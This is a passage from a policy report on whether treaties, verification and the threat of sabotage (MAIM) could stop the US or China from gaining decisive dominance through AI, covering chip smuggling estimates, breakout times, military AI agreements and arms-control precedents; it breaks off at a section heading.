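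Epoch AI estimated these figures in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left legal supply chains. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. It then scaled the number up to about 530,000, assuming that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggled chips. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, which gives about 700,000. Both methods depend on guesses about what investigators and reporters missed, so their rough agreement is only modest support for the estimates.

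In one of the largest cases, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reports that Epoch AI quotes. Nobody has established that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. A treaty inspector would face the same difficulty of knowing that chips were missing without knowing where they were.

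The trade has continued. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace routes that include purchases by universities and shipments through third countries. Inspectors would also start from an uncertain estimate of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and tries to answer it by counting chips from every source, while a companion article estimates the total from what China's models would need.

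*Introducing Plan A* is far more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records should lead to most of the rest. But smugglers may already have moved 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's reckoning and twice the share that Plan A expects to remain hidden. The top of Epoch AI's range is about 7 per cent.

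The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden. Export controls are an American policy that China has no duty to enforce, and selling restricted chips is legal there. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres, which China could declare if it signed a treaty. But a government planning to cheat would hold back the chips with no reliable sales record, and China may have hundreds of thousands of those. Plan A's figure therefore looks plausible if both governments cooperate in the search, but optimistic if one of them doesn't. Larsen (2026) acknowledges in *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, that the team behind the plan remains very uncertain about the future of AI and the best strategy.

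### What a hidden project could do with 1.5 per cent

Suppose a training run would keep every AI chip busy for three months. On 1.5 per cent of those chips, the same run would take 200 months (3 ÷ 0.015), or about 17 years. If the number of chips were the only constraint, inspectors would have plenty of time to detect cheating.

Better algorithms shorten the wait by reducing the compute a run needs. Once that compute had fallen 67-fold, hidden chips could finish the same run in three months. The MIRI treaty draft cites a threefold fall each year, and at that rate a 67-fold fall takes about 3.8 years. A project that began a little before then and accepted a longer run could finish slightly sooner.

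Yet *Introducing Plan A* gives a breakout time of more than a decade. The estimates differ mainly because matching an old training run is much easier than gaining a decisive advantage. After four years, the hidden project would have a model that the rest of the world could have trained at the start. To break out, it would have to set off an intelligence explosion, which also takes chips for experiments and for running large numbers of AI researchers. If all this took a thousand times as much compute as the original run, and the compute needed fell threefold each year, breakout would take about ten years. The thousandfold figure is only an illustration of how both estimates could be right.

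Progress would also reach the hidden project more slowly if the treaty restrained research. The first three rows of the next table start from a threefold yearly fall and apply Plan A's leak estimates, which range from 14 per cent if researchers are cut off from the outside to 67 per cent if research is fully open. These rows assume that the hidden project makes no discoveries of its own.

| Progress available to the hidden project | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to match the old run | Years if the goal takes 1,000 times as much |
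|---|---|---|---|
| 14 per cent leaks | 1.2-fold | 27 | 72 |
| 47 per cent leaks | 1.7-fold | 8 | 22 |
| 67 per cent leaks | 2.1-fold | 6 | 15 |
| All of it, at the older rate | 3-fold | 3.8 | 10 |
| All of it, at a newer estimate | 4-fold | 3.0 | 8 |
| All of it, at the older rate sped up 1.7 times | 6.5-fold | 2.2 | 6 |

The threefold rate is probably out of date. RAND's economic model uses a rate equivalent to a fourfold fall each year. If progress is now 1.7 times as fast, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate, the threefold rate becomes about 6.5-fold. Applying the speed-up to the fourfold rate instead might count the same acceleration twice. At these higher rates, a hidden project could match the old run in two or three years, and the illustrative breakout would come in six to eight years.

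A breakout time of more than a decade is therefore a reasonable estimate if the treaty slows research as well as counting chips. If research continued at the pace of late 2026, the parties should plan for a considerably shorter one. A hidden project would also find it harder to take the lead under Plan A's rising ceiling than under a complete halt. Under a halt, legal models would stop improving, so the project would lead as soon as it passed them. Under Plan A, it would have to overtake competitors that were still improving and had nearly all the chips.

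Audits of declared data centres may leave a larger gap in a treaty than hidden chips do. If the audits missed 6 per cent of the compute, that would be four times Plan A's estimate of how much would go untracked. But a cheater would find this compute harder to use than hidden chips, because it would be in sites that inspectors monitor and other countries could quickly shut down.

If both countries hid the same percentage of their chips, the leader would have far more hidden computing power than the laggard. Epoch AI's estimates imply that at the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents, with roughly 16 million in the United States and about 2 million in China. If each country hid 1.5 per cent of its own, the United States would have 240,000 hidden H100-equivalents and China 30,000. A training run that takes three months on SpaceX's Colossus 2 would take 14 months on America's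 hidden chips and nearly ten years on China's. A fair treaty would therefore have to limit the number of missing chips on each side rather than the percentage, which would require a more complete count from the United States.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspections.

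Daley uses the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year to show that science alone did not determine either number. Suppose instruments had picked out 50 suspicious tremors in a year, and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven a 14 per cent chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but some doubt would have remained with either number. Each government had to decide how much doubt to accept and how much spying to risk.

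Daley expects AI to make this kind of dispute worse through a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less sure whether it is cheating. The treaty's opponents in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better analysis does not necessarily break the loop, because it also makes inspections more useful for spying. A government also has to consider what a future AI system might learn from records it hands over today.

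The nuclear test ban talks faced a similar problem, because a country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and treated the possibility as a decisive objection, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do this unnoticed. In a dispute about AI, someone will likewise always be able to describe another way to hide a few thousand chips.

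Daley's warning is drawn from history, and there is no AI treaty to test it on. The Oxford scheme and Cankaya's draft are both designed to escape the loop by giving inspectors only a verdict. If they worked perfectly, better analysis would reveal little more. Daley calls this property filterability, and thinks it is still conjecture whether any system could provide it against a hostile state. Even a perfect filter would cover only what passes through the treaty's own channels. Each government could still combine the official results with what its satellites and spies found.

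Daley proposes testing monitoring systems before governments commit themselves to positions. Engineers and scientists would work together to measure what the systems detect and what information they leak, and would publish how uncertain the results are. A politician who demanded more access would then need to point to a weakness that the tests had found. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. That took two decades, but Daley wants the AI work to run in short cycles, which could start as unofficial exercises while the two governments are still deciding whether to negotiate.

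## Can military uses of AI be limited by agreement?

An agreement on military AI would let the leading state keep building the best models and restrict only what its armed forces do with them. Diplomats have discussed such rules for more than ten years. They have produced several statements but no binding limits, and most of the statements have little to do with dominance.

### Three different aims

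Most proposals would keep people in charge of the use of force, so that no machine decides by itself whom to attack. Some would only keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Very few would limit the AI-enabled capabilities that could disarm a rival, such as drones that hunt missile launchers, sensors that follow submarines, or defences that stop whatever missiles survive a first strike. Only limits on these capabilities directly address the risk of one state gaining a decisive lead, because a rival that can still retaliate does not have to submit.

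Human approval would hardly slow a disarming strike. If a country had 50 launchers, ten officers could divide up those 50 main targets, spend a minute on each, and approve them all in five minutes. Keeping people in charge of force might help in other ways. Soldiers can refuse an order to turn on their own government, whereas an army of autonomous weapons might obey any small group that controlled it. Human control also makes it less likely that two sides' machines will react to each other and start a battle before any officer can step in.

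Keeping AI out of launch decisions guards mainly against false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false, and an automated system might not have caught the error. But a country that fears losing its deterrent has a reason to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass launch orders to its surviving missiles if its leaders were killed, although people reportedly still had a role in it. A country that is behind in an AI race could feel the same pressure. It would be more able to keep a promise to exclude AI from launch decisions if it were confident that its missiles would survive an attack.

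### What the two governments have agreed

| Arrangement | Status | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| US political declaration, 2023 | Not binding | Wrote it | Has not endorsed it |
| Military AI summits, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Not binding | Endorsed the first two texts | Endorsed only the first |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Not binding, but in both governments' written accounts | Agreed | Agreed |
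| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Described in an interview | Agreed | Agreed, according to the US Treasury secretary |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | A mandate for two more years of talks | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |

The statement on nuclear weapons is the most precise. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for a prudent and responsible approach to military AI.

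The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information behind it. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles would not violate it. American policy was already broader, since the 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* committed the United States to keeping a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement has no means of verification, but it may not need much, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

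Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least by the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the remarks that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made on television the day after the meeting. Bessent used "SI", short for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. He described the understanding in three ways:

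- People should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These would be very different rules. The first could cover a drone choosing a single target, while the last would allow that drone to operate alone once a general had ordered the offensive, which is probably what both armies do now. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that leaves commanders a lot of discretion.

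Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, but that phrase applies equally to civilian AI. A week after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The US government also does not seem to regard the agreement as a limit on its lead. In the same interview, Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to stay ahead.

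More states have signed the broader texts, though these contain less. In February 2023 the United States published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Under the declaration, states should test their systems, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The original version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the November 2023 revision dropped this.

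The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, 61 countries endorsed a *Blueprint for Action* that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did. The texts differed, so the falling numbers do not measure support for a single policy. Still, the two countries whose restraint matters most for preventing dominance have moved away from the process.

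### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main forum for talks on a binding treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already has protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. The talks concern weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the signs were fairly good. The convention's expert group had adopted its report on three years of work by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject on 29 October. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiating for 15 days in each of the next two years and finishing a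 draft protocol by 2028. Seven other countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 working on an "instrument". States will decide whether to make it binding only after drafting it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

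Løvold (2026), a critic of the outcome, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the text grew weaker over the final night. Supporters of a treaty first accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" instead of a "protocol". At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

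The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it lacked a clear mandate for a binding treaty. The critics have the better case when it comes to civilians in current wars, because armies are already using autonomous weapons and the new talks can end without any rules.

The failure of the talks matters less for the question of dominance, because a leading state could obey a ban on fully autonomous weapons, have an officer approve every target, and still be able to disarm its rival. Some observers want to move the talks to a forum where no state has a veto. Other states banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use,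 but it would not bind the states most likely to gain a decisive lead. A deal between Washington and Beijing would not need Russia's consent.

### Why inspectors cannot easily check AI inside a weapon

Vaynman and Volpe propose two tests for any technology that a treaty might limit: whether outsiders can tell its military use from its civilian use, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the rest of the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is also deeply integrated, a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty. A treaty limiting a technology with both problems therefore needs intrusive inspections that are hard for states to accept.

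| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How integrated is it? | Prospects for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes, even from space | Hardly at all | Good |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Deeply, in medicine and food production | Poor |
| Large military drones | Usually | Moderately | Fair |
| Small drones | Often not | Deeply, in consumer electronics | Poor |
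| Targeting software | Hardly ever | Deeply, in commercial AI and military networks | Very poor |

Daley uses the first two rows to explain Vaynman and Volpe's argument. A missile silo is large, fixed in place and has no civilian purpose, so satellites can count silos without anyone entering a base. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and its factory may contain trade secrets that the owner wants to protect.

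The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but still has no standing system of verification. Daley points out that the technology was only part of the reason, as negotiators also disagreed over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The ban may still have discouraged other countries, but the Soviet case matters more for an AI off-ramp, because the danger comes from a powerful state that thinks cheating could give it an advantage.

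Drones are harder to monitor than missile silos but easier to monitor than fermenters. A long-range armed drone has a large airframe and needs a runway or launcher, so satellites and inspectors can often recognise it. Many of the small drones at the front in Ukraine use the same motors, batteries and cameras as hobbyists' drones. Inspectors can count drones of either size without learning how autonomous they are. Software determines whether a drone waits for a pilot's command or chooses its own target, and the owner could change it an hour after the inspectors leave.

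Targeting software does worst on both tests. A program that finds vehicles in satellite images can serve a traffic planner, an insurer or a missile force. Civilian and military uses are even harder to separate for general-purpose models such as Claude, which American planners reportedly used against Iran and which is also sold to ordinary businesses. To check how an army used such a model, inspectors would need to see the instructions and data the army gave it, which could reveal what the army's sensors can detect and which targets it has chosen. Even then, the army could keep another copy of the model elsewhere.

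Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verification for data centres but pessimistic about it for weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They attribute the difficulty with weapons and other mobile devices to both technical limits and political sensitivity.

Guards and cameras can protect a monitoring device in a data centre for years, but one on a drone would leave with the drone, might be captured by an enemy, and would have to report on the drone's behaviour without revealing the drone's position. Armies could instead keep a sealed record of each human approval, using the same kind of cryptographic commitments that researchers propose for data centres, and open it only if someone alleged a violation. Such a record might show that somebody pressed a button, but not that the person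 had time to think or that the army had submitted the records from every weapon.

### Limits on things that can be seen

Negotiators could limit the machines that military AI works through rather than the software itself. An AI system cannot destroy a missile launcher or follow a submarine without sensors, vehicles and weapons, and some of these are large enough to be counted. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation by the other.

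That treaty depended on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable to each other. A state that expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to accept this. No American government has formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China, so limits of this kind would require a change in American policy as well as inspectors.

States could agree to limit their numbers of drones, since large fleets could search for mobile missile launchers or overwhelm a country's air defences. Limits on conventional weapons have worked before. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, allowed each of two groups of states 20,000 tanks and 6,800 combat aircraft, and inspectors could count them because they were large and stayed mostly at known bases. Ukraine and Russia now build millions of drones a year, and inspectors could not count those in the same way.

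Even a low limit on drones might not protect a nuclear force. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A treaty that allowed each side only a thousand drones would still have left Ukraine enough for eight attacks of that size. Russia could have prevented much of the damage with stronger hangars and better guards, which require no agreement.

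A limit makes more sense for drones above a certain range and payload. The parties would need a definition that manufacturers could not evade by later adding a bigger battery or fuel tank. Inspectors would need access to assembly plants, as they had under the INF Treaty, because a car or aircraft factory might switch to drones within months. Both sides would also have to accept that equal numbers would not mean equal strength, since the leader's drones would have better software.

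**Missile defences** are easier to monitor, because a defence against long-range missiles needs large radars that take years to build. The ABM Treaty restricted where each side could put these radars. American intelligence found a forbidden one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, well before it could operate, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. The treaty originally allowed each side 200 interceptors at two sites, and a later protocol cut this to 100 at one.

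AI could make a limit on interceptors outdated. Suppose a country launches all 30 of its warheads that survived a first strike. The defender fires four interceptors at each object it attacks, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, so four destroy an object about 94 per cent of the time. If each warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the defender faces 300 objects instead of 30.

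| Interceptors | Can the defender recognise the decoys? | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 28 |
| 100 | Yes | 7 |
| 1,000 | No | 7 |
| 1,000 | Yes | Almost none |

In this example, software that recognises decoys helps the defender as much as having ten times as many interceptors, and satellites would not detect its deployment. A treaty would therefore have to set the limit on interceptors low enough to leave a deterrent even if the defender had excellent software. A limit of 100 would be low enough here, because seven warheads could still destroy several cities. It would be too high if a better first strike left only ten warheads, because 100 interceptors with good software would stop nearly all of them.

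The limit would also have to be high enough for the United States to defend itself against North Korea, which is the official purpose of its current 44 ground-based interceptors. Such a compromise is possible as long as China would have many more warheads left after an American strike than North Korea has in total. But American policy is moving away from limits on missile defence. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Trump's Golden Dome programme, announced in 2025, is meant to defend the whole country, partly with interceptors in space. China would have little reason to accept limits on its missiles or its AI while there were no limits on Golden Dome.

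**Operations near missile submarines.** Each side could promise to keep its attack submarines, patrol aircraft and underwater drones out of agreed areas where the other's missile submarines operate. This would protect the part of a nuclear force that is hardest to find, and neither side would have to show its submarines to inspectors.

An agreed zone for submarines would have to be large, because the rival would know where to look. Suppose one nuclear explosion could destroy any submarine within 5 kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. Covering a zone of 100,000 square kilometres would take nearly 1,300 warheads, more than four-fifths of the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. If sensors and AI narrowed the submarine's position to a tenth of the zone, about 130 would be enough. The rules would therefore have to cover sensors as well as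 ships, including sensors already on the seabed and sensors that listen from outside the zone.

The country whose submarines the zone protected would have to check for violations. It could spot ships and aircraft fairly easily, but quiet submarines and small underwater drones are much harder to detect, and the laggard would probably have the weaker sensors. A zone would therefore work best near the protected country's coast, where it could install its own listening equipment. For China, that might mean part of the South China Sea, where several countries have competing claims and the United States insists on its right to sail. The United States might accept such a zone if it were temporary, left merchant ships alone and recognised no claim to the sea, especially in return for similar protection near American submarine bases.

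None of these three limits would stop a leader from disabling the networks that carry launch orders. The two governments could promise not to break into each other's nuclear command systems, but such a promise would do badly on both of Vaynman and Volpe's tests. An intruder who is only spying looks much like one who is preparing an attack, and a country could not let inspectors search for intruders without showing them how its command system works.

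## Could the threat of sabotage stop a state from pulling ahead?

Unlike a treaty, a threat of sabotage doesn't need the leading state's consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers can already stop one another from using AI to gain dominance, because each could wreck a rival's project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

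### How MAIM would work

A state that builds superintelligence alone could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it, in which case the AI could destroy everyone. The rivals lose either way, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it produces superintelligence, and a state that foresees this has little reason to start. The researchers think the United States and China are already in this position, without any treaty.

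The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building the data centre underground. Construction might take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage the project.

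They propose several measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war:

- Each state should tell its rivals which projects it would sabotage and how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities.
- Rivals should be able to inspect one another's sites, so that they can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.
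- States should agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

The main red line would be what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that runs without people. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They see the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification and do not expect it to last for decades.

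### Prevention instead of retaliation

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would benefit the attacker. Ignoring the cost of mounting the attack, the gain from success must be more than (1 − π)/π times the damage from a failed strike, where π is the chance of disarming the victim. If π is 1 per cent, the gain must be more than 99 times the damage. Retaliation does not deter states in the same model's race to AGI, because the model assumes that the loser cannot retaliate once the winner has the technology. A threat has to take effect before then, which is why MAIM relies on prevention.

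Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable and find that MAIM lacks most of them. A missile launch is unmistakable, visible in time to respond and easy to trace to its source, whereas progress in AI is gradual and partly hidden, and a cyberattack may be hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging a preventive threat by the standards of a retaliatory one, since a state can fear losing its project without knowing who would sabotage it.

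That answers the point about attribution, but MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in how safely a government can wait. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation. A government with submarines at sea could wait for better information during a crisis, whereas under MAIM a government that waits may lose its only chance to act.

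### How likely must detection be?

Suppose a secret bid for dominance gains G if it succeeds and costs L if a rival detects and stops it in time. If d is the chance of timely detection, the bid is worth (1 − d)G − dL on average. The threat deters it only if that sum is negative, which means:

d > G/(G + L)

| Prize (G) | Loss if stopped (L) | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
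| 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

As the prize grows, deterrence requires more reliable detection, and no spy agency could promise a 99.5 per cent detection rate. An essay from the Lowy Institute argues that a winner-takes-all prize would remove the logic of deterrence entirely and reward whoever deployed an unfinished system first.

The loss from sabotage, L, may also be small. Hendrycks and Khoja quote three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, who object that a state suffers essentially the same loss whether it gives up its project to avoid sabotage or has it destroyed by a rival. In that case L is only the money and time the state wasted. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that the threat would probably have to include wider punishment, which would make it more frightening but also more likely to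 start a war.

"Timely detection" here means that the rival notices the bid, decides to act and succeeds in stopping it. For the overall chance to reach two-thirds, each of these three steps would need a chance of about 87 per cent. But if the bid would fail harmlessly half the time even without interference, the requirement in the first row falls from 67 to 50 per cent.

The formula also assumes that holding back costs nothing. If staying out of the race brings an expected loss of h, because the rival might win it, the condition becomes:

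d > (G + h)/(G + L)

With G = 100, L = 50 and h = 25, the chance of detection must exceed 83 per cent to deter a state. Once h reaches 50, even certain detection is not enough. MAIM therefore works much better if each state believes that the threat also restrains its rival.

### What false alarms do

False alarms make holding back less attractive. If a state that obeys the red line still has a 20 per cent chance of being sabotaged by mistake, h is 20 per cent of L, or 10 in this example, and the required detection rate rises from 67 to 73 per cent. Spies who report every suspicious sign will catch more real bids, but they will also raise more false alarms, which give the rival less reason to hold back.

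Most alarms could be false even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 2 per cent chance of making a secret bid for dominance in any year. Suppose also that an intelligence agency would spot a real bid 90 per cent of the time and mistake innocent work for one 5 per cent of the time. Real bids would then trigger an alarm in 1.8 per cent of years and innocent work in 4.9 per cent, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

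In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report falsely described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, unnamed sources told Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to write the report, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and officials found the mistake only shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

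People did catch that error in time. A false report about a secret AI project would be harder to disprove, because the evidence would be inside a rival's data centres rather than on a ship at sea.

### Would the laggard expect to lose everything?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and gives a probability for each. The essay, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), assumes that the United States is ahead.

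| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |
| All three | About 25% |

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the total is sensitive to them. It would be 39 per cent if each estimate were ten percentage points higher, and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

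China has good reasons to fear American dominance through AI. An American promise to respect China's sovereignty would run into the commitment problem, because China could not be sure the United States would keep its word once dominant. American rhetoric makes such a promise harder to believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

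But Chinese leaders would also have to believe that superintelligence was possible, that it was close, and that it could overcome their nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that influential figures in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss the idea as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If Chinese leaders think they can follow closely in such a contest, they have no need to attack.

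Russia might feel more threatened than China because it cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### Would it notice in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that rivals would mostly watch chips and data centres, and so could miss a breakthrough that might come from a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations with R1, a strong model developed for much less money than its American competitors. Spies can therefore miss important progress. But R1 helped a laggard catch up, and a bid for dominance would probably need far more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

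Arnold also worries that work divided among many laboratories would stretch intelligence agencies, that a sudden advance might leave no time to respond, and that governments could spread false information about their progress. Spying could increase the danger, because an agent checking for a forbidden project can also steal the methods needed to build one. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side considers attacking because it expects the other to attack first.

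Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the United States could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid.

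The comparison with the grid is weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not measure the speed-up there precisely. A foreign government would have much less data for judging whether a company had crossed the line. MIRI adds that AIs that write software are so similar to AIs that do AI research that a developer could move from one to the other in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack.

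Delaney points out that very fast AI progress might catch China unawares, while slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) fits best between these extremes, if a breakthrough takes months or a few years to lead to dominance.

### Could it stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that a determined state could already use sabotage to stop a rival from pulling ahead, because frontier AI depends on huge sites, a fragile supply of chips, and companies with lax security. MIRI is more doubtful. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and a developer whose training run goes wrong can return to a saved copy. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down.

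The scale of US computing capacity is another obstacle to sabotage. By Epoch AI's figures, destroying all of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre would eliminate about 7 per cent of the AI compute the United States had at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it has now. Cutting off electricity might not work quickly either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

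A delay could still help a state that is only slightly behind. A six-month delay, the length in Delaney's definition, would cancel most of China's average lag of seven months. Hendrycks and colleagues also list stealing model weights as covert sabotage, since it narrows the gap without destroying anything. But neither delay nor theft would give China more chips, and the leader could start pulling ahead again after each setback.

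The laggard's safest options for sabotage, such as cyberattacks, will probably weaken as the gap widens, even as its reasons to act grow stronger. Chinese models already trail the best American ones at cyberattacks, and American developers can use their own models to find and repair security weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

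### Would either side risk a war?

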